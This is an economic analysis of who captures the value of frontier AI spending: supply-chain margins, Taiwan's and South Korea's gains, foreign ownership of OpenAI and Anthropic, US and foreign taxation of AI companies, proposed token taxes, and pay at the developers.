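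Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and AMD as well as Nvidia, and the split for those chips is probably different. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, so they pay less to an outside designer and keep more of the money. They still have to pay the foreign factories, but the rest of the money moves between American companies.

Money also comes in from foreign customers. If they supplied about a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2026, as they did in 2025, they paid the company about $11 billion in the first nine months. On the assumptions above, about $5 billion of its costs in that period ended up abroad. By these estimates, the United States took in roughly twice as much through Anthropic as it sent out, before any payments to foreign shareholders.

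### Do American chip designers' margins settle the matter?

In the example of $100 spent on a new data centre, American chip designers keep the largest margins in the supply chain, so import figures overstate how much of the hardware money goes to Asia. If the whole server rack counts as foreign because it crosses the border, and the rest of the data centre counts as American, the United States receives only $33. Tracing the money to each company raises that to $67, and Nvidia's margin accounts for the entire increase.

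The American lead is even larger in profit than in spending, and profit is closer to the rent that counts toward a capture share. Of the developer's $100, the cloud provider makes about $19 of operating profit and Nvidia about $12, while TSMC and SK Hynix make about $1 each. American companies earn about 94% of the profit at these four steps. Counting the developer's own loss would reduce the American total by about $4 and the American share to 93%. So foreign suppliers do not greatly reduce the host country's share, at least while the cloud company and the chip designer are both American.

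There are three reasons not to treat the whole margin as American income. Nvidia's shareholders live in many countries, so some of the profit leaves the United States. The company also pays for research out of the $15, and many of its engineers work in Israel, India and Taiwan. Finally, the split between Nvidia and its manufacturers depends on bargaining power, which could shift. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia could not easily replace it. If TSMC and SK Hynix both doubled their prices and Nvidia absorbed the cost, another $4 of the $100 would go to Asia.

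A shortage at any step in the supply chain can move profit to the country that controls that step, even if the same companies still build the best models. Something like this has already begun with memory chips, whose prices rose steeply from late 2025 as AI companies competed for supply. The operating margin of South Korea's SK Hynix reached about 58% in the last quarter of that year.

If competition from other American designers reduced Nvidia's margin, the money would instead go to cloud companies and developers, or to users through lower prices. Much of the money that went to users could leave the United States, since many of them are abroad.

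### What Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands gain

A few dollars in every hundred can matter a great deal to a small economy. Taiwan's GDP is a little under $0.9 trillion, compared with about $30 trillion for the United States. Relative to GDP, Taiwan receives about one and a half times as much as the United States from a developer's spending and more than five times as much from a new data centre, even though it has no frontier developer of its own.

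The effect is visible in Taiwan's national figures. Its exports rose by about 35% in 2025, to roughly $640 billion, and servers and chips accounted for most of the increase. The economy grew by more than 8%, the fastest rate since 2010. In January 2026 exports were about 70% higher than a year earlier, but that figure exaggerates the increase because the Lunar New Year holiday fell in January in 2025 and in February in 2026.

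South Korea shows that a chip boom need not lift the whole economy. Its semiconductor exports rose by about 22% in 2025, to a record $173 billion, and in January 2026 they were roughly double those of a year earlier, though the same caution about the holiday applies. Yet the economy grew by only about 1% in 2025, partly because construction was shrinking. Not all of these chips go into AI servers, but AI has also raised the price of memory for phones and laptops, so South Korea earns more even from buyers who have nothing to do with AI.

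The Netherlands gains least of the three, even though no one else makes ASML's most advanced machines. ASML's sales were about €33 billion in 2025, in an economy of more than €1.1 trillion, and a good part of that money went to foreign suppliers such as Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's mirrors and lenses. A monopoly on an essential machine can give a country strong influence over export controls but only a small share of the money, because chipmakers spend far more on everything else.

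## Who owns the profits of the leading AI companies?

People and institutions in the United States own roughly $70 to $87 of every $100 that the leading American AI companies earn after tax, and foreign shareholders own the rest. The range is wide because the companies' accounts don't show where all their shareholders live, so any estimate has to start from official figures for the American stock market as a whole.

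### Foreign ownership of American shares

Foreigners held $19.86 trillion of American equities at the end of June 2025, according to the U.S. Treasury's annual survey, *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities* (2026). That was 18.3% of the market, which the Treasury estimates at $108.6 trillion, up from 11.0% in 2008. Foreign holdings grew by $3.0 trillion in the year to June 2025, about three-quarters of it from higher share prices.

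The 18.3% figure probably understates foreign ownership of a large listed company. The market total includes private family businesses, which foreigners rarely own. It also counts many companies twice, once directly and once through the mutual funds that own them. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* give enough detail to remove some of these items. They put foreign holdings at $22.2 trillion in mid-2026.

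| What the market total includes | Market total | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|
| All equities and mutual funds (June 2025) | $108.6 trillion | 18.3% |
| All equities, without mutual funds (June 2026) | $109.2 trillion | 20.3% |
| Publicly traded equities only (June 2026) | $93.6 trillion | 23.7% |
| The same, without exchange-traded funds | $77.9 trillion | 28.5% |

Exchange-traded funds are baskets of securities that trade like a single share, so including them also counts companies twice. The last figure is slightly too high, because some of the foreigners' $22.2 trillion is in funds that hold bonds or non-American shares. Foreigners therefore probably own about a quarter of a typical large American company.

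### What the survey misses

The Treasury survey covers portfolio investment, which generally means stakes of less than 10% of a company's votes. Larger stakes count as direct investment and appear in other statistics. In principle, the survey includes small stakes in private companies, but most of its data come from custodians, the banks that hold securities for investors. Private shares often have no custodian, so the survey is a poor guide to who owns a company like OpenAI.

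The survey also records where an account is held, which may not be where the owner lives. In the survey's country figures (U.S. Treasury, 2026), the Cayman Islands, Ireland and Luxembourg hold $5.0 trillion of American equities, a quarter of all foreign holdings. Most of this money belongs to investors elsewhere. The U.S. Treasury's *Preliminary Report on Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities at End-June 2025* (2026) warns that the data miss the true owner when an investor uses a custodian in a third country.

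Some of these hidden owners are American. If a university in Boston invests in a Cayman hedge fund that buys Nvidia shares, the survey counts those shares as foreign-owned. Even in the extreme case where Americans owned all $2.16 trillion of the Cayman holdings, the foreign share of the market would fall only from 18.3% to 16.3%, so financial centres probably don't change the foreign share much. But they make it much harder to tell which foreign countries receive the profits.

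Foreign governments held only about 2% of the American stock market, or $2.2 trillion of equities, through official investors such as central banks and state investment funds.

### Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet

The lists of large shareholders at Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, show little about the owners' nationality. Vanguard and BlackRock, both American fund managers, are near the top of all three, but they hold the shares for clients, many of whom live abroad. The best available estimate is therefore the foreign-owned share of the whole stock market, which is 18% in the low case and 29% in the high case.

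The actual figures could differ somewhat by company. Founders who live in the United States still own part of Alphabet and Nvidia, which leaves less for foreigners. But foreign investors who want American shares usually buy the largest companies, and all three are in every major global index.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has one very large foreign shareholder, the Japanese investment company SoftBank. SoftBank had invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI by October 2026 and owned about 13% of it, according to 新浪网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026).

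The other large holders are American. Microsoft owned about 27% after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, according to 金融界's *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026), and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation received about 26%. Both percentages have since fallen because OpenAI sold new shares. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia. If all the money arrives and nobody else invests, Microsoft and the foundation will each own about 23%, Amazon 6% and Nvidia 4%. That leaves about 31% for staff and other investors, among them MGX of Abu Dhabi.

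SoftBank's 13% is the direct foreign stake in OpenAI. Foreigners also own part of OpenAI indirectly through Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which together own about 33%. If foreigners own a quarter of those three companies, their indirect stake is another 8%.

The OpenAI Foundation's stake is harder to assign to a country because a non-profit has no shareholders. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation's interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and that it made about $41 million in grants that year. The benefit will eventually go wherever the foundation spends the money, and its stated mission is to benefit all of humanity. If it spent half the money abroad, another 11% of OpenAI's profit would leave the United States.

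### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, selling shares at $83 each and raising $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. The shares opened at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and closed just above $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

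Amazon and Google were Anthropic's best-known large shareholders before its listing. In June, Fortune (2026) put Google's stake at roughly 14% and cited estimates for Amazon in the mid-to-high teens. Founders, staff and investment funds owned most of the rest. GIC, a Singaporean state fund, led a $30 billion funding round in February 2026. At the reported valuation of $380 billion, the whole round bought about 8% of the company, so GIC must have bought less than that. GIC was also one of six co-leaders of the next round, at a valuation of $965 billion, and the only foreign one listed in MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*. Britain's Baillie Gifford was another significant investor.

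The listing changed this ownership less than its size suggests. It sold $81.3 billion of shares at $83 each, which is about 980 million shares, or 7% of those in issue. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4%. A group of suppliers also bought $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Four American companies and an arm of Taiwan's TSMC bought the other $6 billion, so the TSMC arm's stake is at most about half a percent.

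These percentages will change. Lichtenberg's figures imply about 13.3 billion shares in issue, but the $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer price implies about 18 billion. The difference is apparently shares that staff, Amazon and others have a right to receive later. Amazon's unconverted notes account for about 1.5 billion of these. If most of the rest go to staff in the United States, the foreign share of Anthropic will fall slightly.

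### Profits without control

A foreign shareholder can have a right to profits without a say in how the company uses its technology. Amazon, Google and TSMC hold Anthropic's Class N shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares carry the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no vote, except where the law requires one. They generally convert to voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Foreigners who bought ordinary shares in the listing can vote, but the founders can outvote them.

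The other developers have similar arrangements. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI with about a quarter of the shares, so SoftBank can't outvote it. Alphabet's two founders hold just over half of the votes with roughly a tenth of the shares. Foreign ownership of these companies could rise a good deal and reduce the American share of the profits without changing who controls them.

Investors can also have influence without votes. OpenAI still spends about twice what it earns, so an investor that can provide another $30 billion has some bargaining power.

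### American shares in foreign suppliers

Americans also own foreign companies, so some of the profit that goes abroad comes back. Americans held $15.2 trillion of foreign equities at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of the value of U.S. equities that foreigners held six months earlier (U.S. Treasury, 2026). Most of these holdings have little to do with AI. The three countries with the main foreign suppliers account for 11% of the total: $668 billion in Taiwan, $598 billion in the Netherlands and $360 billion in South Korea.

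The Treasury's release doesn't break this down by company, but a rough estimate is possible for TSMC, which makes up more than two-fifths of the value of Taiwan's stock market. If Americans held Taiwanese shares in proportion to the market, they would own about $280 billion of TSMC, or a little over a fifth of the company. They probably own more, since TSMC's shares also trade in New York. The Dutch figure is less informative about ASML because many international companies, such as Airbus, are legally Dutch.

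This offset is small for frontier AI because foreign suppliers earn little of the profit. In the earlier breakdown of $100 of a developer's spending, the American cloud provider and Nvidia made about $31 of operating profit, while TSMC and SK Hynix made about $2. Foreign shareholders own $6 to $9 of the $31. If Americans own a quarter of TSMC and a fifth of SK Hynix, their share of the $2 is about 45 cents. Counting by shareholders instead of headquarters therefore reduces the American share of the four companies' combined pre-tax profit from 94% to between 68% and 78%.

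### Countries that own less of their own companies

Google DeepMind shows how a country can host a leading AI laboratory but receive almost none of the profits. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Its headquarters are still in London, and it develops Google's Gemini models, but customers' payments for Gemini go to Google. DeepMind's British company earns most of its income by charging other parts of Alphabet for research. In 2021 it had revenue of about £1.3 billion and a profit of about £100 million. These figures depend on what Alphabet decides to pay for the research, so they are a poor measure of the research's value.

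British investors own some of Alphabet. Accounts in Britain hold $2.06 trillion of American equities, about a tenth of all foreign holdings, which suggests that British investors own 2% to 3% of a typical large American company. They would receive the same $2 or $3 of each $100 of profit if Alphabet's DeepMind laboratory were in California. Hosting the laboratory benefits Britain mainly through its staff's pay and the taxes on that pay.

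Keeping DeepMind independent wouldn't necessarily have kept the profits in Britain. Foreigners owned about 58% of the shares in British listed companies at the end of 2022, according to the Office for National Statistics. Foreign investors also own more than 70% of Taiwan's TSMC. Investors in a smaller country usually spread their money across the world, and foreigners buy many of the shares in local companies. The United States is unusual in that its residents own most of a very large stock market.

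American and other foreign investors receive part of the profits of Tencent and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese AI developers. Tencent's largest shareholder is Prosus, a Dutch-listed company under South African control that owns more than a fifth of Tencent. Both Tencent and Alibaba are legally Cayman Islands companies, so the Treasury counts American investments in them in its $2.5 trillion figure for the Cayman Islands, not in its $300 billion figure for mainland China.

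### Dividing $100 of profit

An estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic has to include both direct foreign stakes and those that foreigners hold through American companies. If foreigners own a fraction d of a developer directly, American listed companies own c, and foreigners own a fraction q of those companies, then:

foreign share = d + c × q

For OpenAI, c is 33%, and for Anthropic it is 28%, the combined stake of Amazon and Google. The estimates below set q at 18% in the low case and 29% in the high case, and apply the same percentages to the 7% of Anthropic that investors bought in the listing. They count the OpenAI Foundation as American. For the remaining investors and staff, the foreign share is a guess of 10% in the low case and 25% in the high case.

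| Company | Low foreign share | High foreign share | American part of $100 after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Microsoft or Alphabet | 18% | 29% | $71 to $82 |
| OpenAI | 22% | 30% | $70 to $78 |
| Anthropic | 13% | 26% | $74 to $87 |

SoftBank accounts for most of the difference in foreign ownership between OpenAI and Anthropic. US taxes on dividends paid to foreigners would raise the share of profits that stays in the country. So would a public stake, such as the 5% of OpenAI that the company might give the government (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*).

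The foreign share of the rent may be smaller than the foreign share of the profit, because late investors pay for the profits they expect. Someone who bought Anthropic at $83 a share should expect only an ordinary return if the price was about right. The gain went to earlier owners. Technopolis News reports that Amazon's notes convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, so at $83 those shares were worth 16 to 40 times what Amazon paid. Some foreign investors also bought early enough to gain a lot. Anthropic's valuation nearly quadrupled in the nine months after GIC led the February round. But if most foreigners bought later than most Americans, the United States has kept more of the rent than the table suggests.

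National income statistics overstate the American share of leading AI companies' profits. Statisticians subtract dividends paid to foreigners, but they generally do not subtract foreign portfolio investors' share of the profits a company keeps. Nvidia and Alphabet pay only a small part of their profits as dividends, so most of the foreign shareholders' share still counts as American income.

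## How much does the host government collect?

The US federal government collects a small share of the leading AI companies' profits. In their latest annual accounts, Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta reported about $537 billion of US profit and $37 billion of federal income tax on it, or 6.9%, compared with the official rate of 21%. Most of the gap comes from deductions for new equipment and research, and the companies will owe much of that tax later. Anthropic and OpenAI have probably paid very little corporate tax so far because of their losses, but their employees are likely to pay a lot of tax.

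### How a 21% rate becomes 7%

Suppose an American AI company reports a profit of $100 to its shareholders for 2026. It bought $60 of servers that year, and a third of the profit left after deducting them comes from foreign customers. These figures are invented, but the tax rules are the ones that apply in 2026.

| Step | Amount left |
|---|---|
| Profit reported to shareholders | $100 |
| Deduct the full cost of the servers now instead of over five years (−$48) | $52 |
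| Deduct employees' shares at their current value instead of their value when granted (−$4) | $48 |
| Deduct a third of the profit from foreign customers (−$5.30) | $42.70 |
| Tax at 21% | $9 |
| Tax after a $2 credit for research | $7 |

The equipment rule makes the largest difference. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they start using it. The rule doesn't cover most buildings, whose cost companies deduct over 39 years. The company in the example saves about $10 of tax on its servers in the first year but pays it back over the next four, when it has nothing left to deduct. At 5% interest, the delay is worth only about $1. A company that keeps buying more servers can postpone the tax for much longer. *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes* (Wamhoff and Gardner, 2026) compares this to an interest-free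 loan from the government.

The same 2025 law lets companies deduct the cost of American research immediately. The table doesn't show this because companies also deduct research immediately in their accounts for shareholders. From 2022 to 2024 they had to spread the deduction over five years, and the law let them claim the remainder in 2025 or over 2025 and 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla saved $13.8 billion this way in 2025, according to Wamhoff and Gardner, so part of their low tax rate is temporary. Companies still have to spread the cost of research abroad over fifteen years.

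An American company pays a rate of about 14% on profit from foreign customers, as long as it makes the sale itself. In 2026 the rate rose slightly from 13.1%, by less than the scheduled increase to 16.4%. Tech Oversight Project's *Trump Handouts to Big Tech* (2025) incorrectly describes the 2025 law as a permanent extension of the earlier low rate. The deduction that produces the low rate is worth less to a company with little taxable profit. The chip designer AMD reported that deducting research faster had reduced its future tax benefits on foreign income, according to Accounting Today's *Trump's tax cut delivers at least $65B windfall to corporations*.

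A separate minimum tax of 15% applies to companies with average profits above $1 billion, but it also allows the fast deduction for equipment. In the example, the minimum is $7.80, less than the $9 due before the research credit, so it makes no difference.

Past losses matter most for Anthropic and OpenAI. A company can use them to offset up to 80% of its taxable profit in any later year. If OpenAI made $10 billion of taxable profit and had enough past losses, it would pay 21% of $2 billion, or 4.2% of its taxable profit. Most of Anthropic's reported loss came from revaluing convertible notes, which generally isn't deductible. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. But Anthropic can deduct the shares its employees receive, which are worth a great deal after its listing.

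### What the largest companies owed

The table gives current federal tax, the tax a company owes for the year, excluding any it has postponed. The Nvidia figures come from Gardner (2026), *Nvidia’s Tax Bill Shows It’s Not Just Zero-Tax Corporations*. The others come from *Corporate Tax Avoidance*, a database kept by the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), which campaigns for higher corporate taxes.

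| Company | American profit | Current federal tax | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (year to January 2026) | $123 billion | $19.0 billion | 15.5% |
| Alphabet (2025) | $144 billion | $11.4 billion | 7.9% |
| Meta (2025) | $79 billion | $2.8 billion | 3.6% |
| Microsoft (year to June 2026) | $101 billion | $2.5 billion | 2.4% |
| Amazon (2025) | $89 billion | $1.2 billion | 1.4% |

These are taxes on whole companies, and only Nvidia earns most of its profit from AI. Alphabet and Meta still live mainly on advertising.

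ITEP goes too far in counting the whole gap between these rates and 21% as tax avoided, because the deductions are legal and some only delay the tax. Microsoft's annual report shows another $12.8 billion of federal tax that the company expects to pay later. Including it would raise Microsoft's rate from 2.4% to about 15%. But the government hasn't collected that money yet, and it may wait a long time if Microsoft's spending on data centres keeps growing.

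Nvidia pays the highest rate largely because it owns few factories or data centres, so it has little equipment to deduct. A cloud company, by contrast, can reduce its federal tax by $21 in the year it spends $100 on servers. By the earlier estimates, about $50 of that spending becomes operating profit for Nvidia, which pays about $8 of federal tax on it. The construction boom therefore reduces federal revenue at first, unless other suppliers and workers pay enough extra tax to make up the difference. Annual corporate tax revenue fell by $65 billion across all industries after the 2025 law, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon, Walmart Win Chunk of $65 Billion Trump Tax Cut Windfall* (2026).

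### Why Ireland collects more from Microsoft than Washington does

Two American companies, Nvidia and Microsoft, divide the taxes they pay in cash differently between countries. Nvidia's figures come from *Income Taxes*, the tax note in its annual report, and Microsoft's come from its own report.

| Income tax paid | Nvidia | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $16.8 billion | $6.2 billion |
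| American states and cities | $2.1 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Largest foreign recipient | $1.3 billion (Israel) | $6.5 billion (Ireland) |
| Other countries | $0.2 billion | $5.5 billion |
| American share | 93% | 43% |

Microsoft produces and distributes much of what it sells abroad through a regional centre in Ireland, which earned 81% of the company's foreign profit, or about $50 billion. Gardner (2026) reports in *Microsoft Reports a 2.44 Percent Federal Tax Rate* that the company booked 38% of its worldwide income in Ireland in 2025 but had 3% of its employees there.

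The division depends on transfer prices, the prices that parts of the same company charge each other. If the Irish subsidiary pays the American parent little for the right to sell its software, more of the profit ends up in Ireland. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, is seeking $28.9 billion from Microsoft for 2004 to 2013, mainly over its transfer prices. Microsoft disputes the claim.

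The United States also taxes the profits of American companies' foreign subsidiaries, but it gives credit for tax paid abroad. From 2026 the US tax on $100 of this profit is $12.60, and the company can subtract 90% of the foreign tax from it. Ireland now taxes large groups at 15%, so the credit is $13.50, which exceeds the US tax, and the company owes the United States nothing on that profit.

AI developers have less reason to follow Microsoft's example than older software companies did. A developer that owns its models in the United States and sells directly to foreigners pays about 14% in tax, slightly less than the Irish rate. If Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models and their foreign contracts in the United States, the American government will collect most of the corporate tax on their foreign sales once they have used up their losses.

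### Employees and shareholders

Governments usually collect much more tax on income paid to an employee than on income a company keeps as profit. In California, the engineer from the first section pays about $97,000 in federal and state taxes on the $200,000 of rent in their pay. If the developer kept that $200,000 as profit, it would pay at most $42,000 in federal tax on it, and probably much less.

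Taxes on employees' shares are already large. Microsoft withheld $5.6 billion of shares to cover its employees' tax in the year to June 2026, more than twice its current federal income tax. Some of that money went to other governments, since many employees work abroad. When shares vest, the tax deduction saves the company at most 21% of their value, while a well-paid American employee pays up to 37% in tax on them, so the Treasury usually collects more than it loses.

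American shareholders pay up to 23.8% in federal tax on dividends and long-term gains, but they owe nothing on a gain until they sell. If they hold the shares until death, their heirs never owe tax on that gain. Pension funds, universities and charities are mostly exempt.

Foreign shareholders pay even less to the United States. The standard tax on their dividends is 30%, though treaties commonly reduce it to 15%. They normally pay nothing on gains from selling shares, so SoftBank could sell its OpenAI stake at a large gain without owing US tax. Foreign state funds such as Singapore's GIC are generally exempt from tax on both dividends and gains. Microsoft declared $27 billion of dividends in its latest year. If foreigners own 18% to 29% of the company, as estimated earlier, a 15% tax on their share of the dividends would raise $0.7 billion to $1.2 billion. The dividend tax raises nothing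 from a developer that pays no dividends.

Corporate tax is therefore the main way the United States collects anything from foreign owners. A 21% tax would collect $3.80 to $6.10 from foreigners' part of each $100 of Microsoft's American profit. At Microsoft's current rate of 2.4%, it collects 40 to 70 cents. A low corporate rate raises foreigners' income as well as Americans', and in this respect it reduces the national capture share.

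### What states give up for data centres

About three dozen American states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. Servers make up about $67 of each $100 spent on a new data centre, so a state with a 6% sales tax that exempts them gives up about $4. Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, gave up about $1.6 billion in the year to June 2025.

The exemption moves money from a state's taxpayers to a company's owners, most of whom are American, so only the foreign owners' share leaves the country. A state may gain if the data centre would otherwise have gone elsewhere, since local governments still collect property tax on it. But if every state offers the exemption, the states together collect less tax, because companies would have built most of the data centres somewhere in the United States anyway.

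States lose corporate tax too, because most of them start from the federal definition of profit. ITEP's *88 corporations paid zero tax in 2025* finds that companies with no federal tax bill paid states an average of 1.4%, compared with a typical rate of about 6%. Microsoft, by contrast, owed states and cities $2.7 billion for its latest year, slightly more than its current federal tax. This is probably because some large states, including California, don't allow the immediate deduction for equipment.

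### Chip levies and government stakes

The Trump administration has tried to take a direct share of some AI revenue. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, but the government did not make the agreement a formal rule. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China a stronger chip, the H200, if the government received 25%. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so in January 2026 the government began charging a 25% tariff on such chips when they arrive in the United States from Taiwan on their way to China.

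This tariff raises more per sale than corporate tax. If Nvidia makes $60 of profit on a $100 sale to China, corporate tax at 14% raises about $8, while the tariff raises $25. But the tariff raises money only if there are sales, and Nvidia said in February 2026 that it had not yet earned any revenue from the H200 in China. China's government was discouraging purchases.

The US government also owns shares. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised as grants. It has no stake in a frontier developer, and the gift of 5% of OpenAI is still only a proposal. At the valuation in OpenAI's 2026 funding round, 5% would be worth about $42 billion, more than the five companies in the table owed in federal tax for a year.

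A 5% stake entitles the government to 5% of a company's after-tax profit. For a company that paid the full 21%, this equals raising the corporate tax rate by about four percentage points. Deductions reduce tax revenue but not the value of a stake, which can grow even while the company reports no taxable profit. But the public loses money if the company fails, and a government that owns part of a developer has a financial reason to regulate it lightly.

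### Token taxes and wealth funds

Several Americans have proposed taxes on AI use, but none of the proposals below is in force. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) describes the main ones. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge on each token. Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed adding 10% to token charges and reserving the money for displaced workers. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, proposed a token tax that would pay into a workforce fund. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the idea of a 3% tax on revenue from model use.

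Amodei's tax would have raised up to $1 billion on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, and Weinberg's about $2.6 billion, if the taxes had not changed how much customers bought. These are modest sums, but both taxes would apply even when a developer made a loss.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing tokens at a percentage of their price, with cloud companies checking the token counts and reporting what developers owe. A percentage avoids two problems with a fixed charge per token. Dave Friedman, a critic whom Wossnig cites, points out that developers decide how to divide text into tokens and could reduce the count without changing the service. Token prices have also fallen about two-hundredfold a year, so a fixed charge that seemed small at first would soon exceed the price.

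Their version would exempt businesses that use AI to make something else, because taxing them would discourage investment. That exemption would cover most of Anthropic's revenue. A 10% tax on only its subscriptions would have raised at most $0.7 billion over the nine months. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers would pay nothing, which Irwin and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

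A public wealth fund would invest AI revenue or hold shares in AI companies and spend the returns, as Alaska has done with oil money since the 1970s. President Trump ordered a plan for a federal fund in February 2025, but the Commerce Department holds the government's Intel shares directly.

The timing of AI profits limits what any profit-based scheme can do. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which a single company sells AI that replaces some workers. At first, the company's profits are too small to compensate the displaced workers, even if the government taxes away all the profits. Later, the profits grow large enough. AI developers' current losses fit the early stage of this model, although today's market has several competing sellers.

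### What other governments can claim

Other governments collect fairly little from American developers' profits. A country can normally tax a foreign company's profit only if the company has a substantial presence there, such as an office that makes sales. Wossnig notes that British customers of a company like OpenAI sign contracts with its Irish subsidiary or its American parent, so the profit on those sales doesn't appear in Britain.

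Digital services taxes are meant to get around this by taxing revenue. Britain's 2% tax on search engines, social media and online marketplaces raised about £800 million in the 2024–25 tax year. France charges 3% on a similar range of services. Selling access to an AI model doesn't clearly fall into any of the British categories, so the tax may miss most AI revenue unless Parliament extends it. American opposition makes an extension harder. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

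Withholding taxes apply when money leaves the country. A government could treat payments for AI as royalties and keep part of them, but treaties usually cap the rate, and the treaty between Britain and the United States sets it at zero.

The global minimum tax, which about 140 countries agreed on in 2021, is meant to make large companies pay at least 15% wherever they operate. Under a January 2026 agreement, other countries exempt American groups from the rules that would have let those countries charge extra tax on profits booked elsewhere. They can still top up the tax on profits booked within their own borders. This helps Ireland, where American companies book a lot of profit, much more than it helps France or India, where they mainly have customers.

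Value added tax (VAT) is probably the most dependable source of revenue, because foreign developers already have to charge it to consumers in Britain and the European Union. The British government receives £3.33 from a £20 monthly subscription. Businesses can generally reclaim the tax, and consumers might have spent the money on something else that carried VAT, so only part of the VAT collected is extra revenue.

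### A simulation of an automated Britain

These taxes could matter much more if foreign AI came to do a large part of a country's work. Wossnig simulates such an economy, using Britain as the example. In the simulation, robots do most of the routine work, and AI owned by a foreign company does most of the office work. Once the simulated economy matures, 13.1% of its output leaves the country each year as payments to that company.

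The 13% figure is a model result, not a forecast. It follows almost directly from Wossnig's assumption that the owner keeps a quarter of the value produced by office work, which makes up about half of the economy. For scale, 13% of Britain's current GDP is about $500 billion, nearly five times what Anthropic and OpenAI together would earn worldwide in a year at their latest quarterly rate.

Corporate tax raises almost nothing in the model, because British companies deduct the payments as a cost and competition removes most other profit. The table shows how much the alternative taxes raise and how much of Britain's capital foreigners eventually own.

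| Policy in the model | Revenue (share of output) | Capital owned by foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| No new tax | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% withholding on payments abroad, given to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2% | 48% |

The levy raises the same amount whether the servers are in London or Oregon, because it applies where customers use the AI. Attracting data centres therefore adds little tax revenue in the model's long run.

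The ranking of the taxes stays the same when Wossnig varies the size of the foreign owner's share, but the ownership figures depend heavily on the assumption that the owner spends all its income on British assets. If it took the money home instead, it would end up owning none of Britain's capital, although Britain would be poorer. When Wossnig lets the owner supply less AI in response to the taxes, output falls to about 78% of its untaxed level, but this figure also depends heavily on assumptions. The 30% withholding rate is far above what most treaties allow.

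Wossnig also runs the model with a domestic owner, as in the United States. The payments then stay in the country and increase wealth inequality, and the government can collect part of them through ordinary taxes on wealth, dividends and capital gains. Britain would need new taxes or new treaties to collect much from AI, while the United States could do so by changing its own tax law.

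## How many jobs and how much pay does frontier AI create at home?

Under the assumptions below, workers at Anthropic, at OpenAI and on American data centre construction sites together earn about $17 billion a year more than they would without frontier AI. Nearly two-thirds of that goes to fewer than 10,000 people at the two developers. Job losses offset part of the gain, but no reliable count of them exists.

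### Why a job is worth less than its pay

Only the rent in a job's pay, meaning the amount above what the worker could earn elsewhere, counts as a gain to the country. If an electrician earns $100,000 a year building a data centre and could earn $80,000 wiring hospitals, the rent is $20,000.

If the electrician would otherwise have been unemployed, the gain is close to the full $100,000. Announcements of new jobs usually count every job this way, which makes sense in a deep recession but not when skilled workers are scarce. A Goldman Sachs analyst expects the United States to need roughly 500,000 more workers by 2030 just to meet growing demand for power, so few electricians are likely to be idle.

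### Pay at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Revenue per employee over the previous twelve months was more than $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million a year earlier, so revenue has grown much faster than the number of jobs.

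Anthropic's staff cost $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, or 19 cents of each dollar of revenue. If headcount grew at a steady rate, it averaged about 3,200 over those six months, and the average employee cost nearly $2 million a year. Most of that cost is probably share-based pay, which rose by $1.9 billion from the first half of 2025, while cash pay rose by $510 million.

These costs may understate what employees received, because companies generally record share awards at their value on the grant date. Sacra reports that in February 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares at a valuation of about $350 billion. By the November listing, the valuation was more than four times as high. The increase in value after the grant counts as a gain to shareholders.

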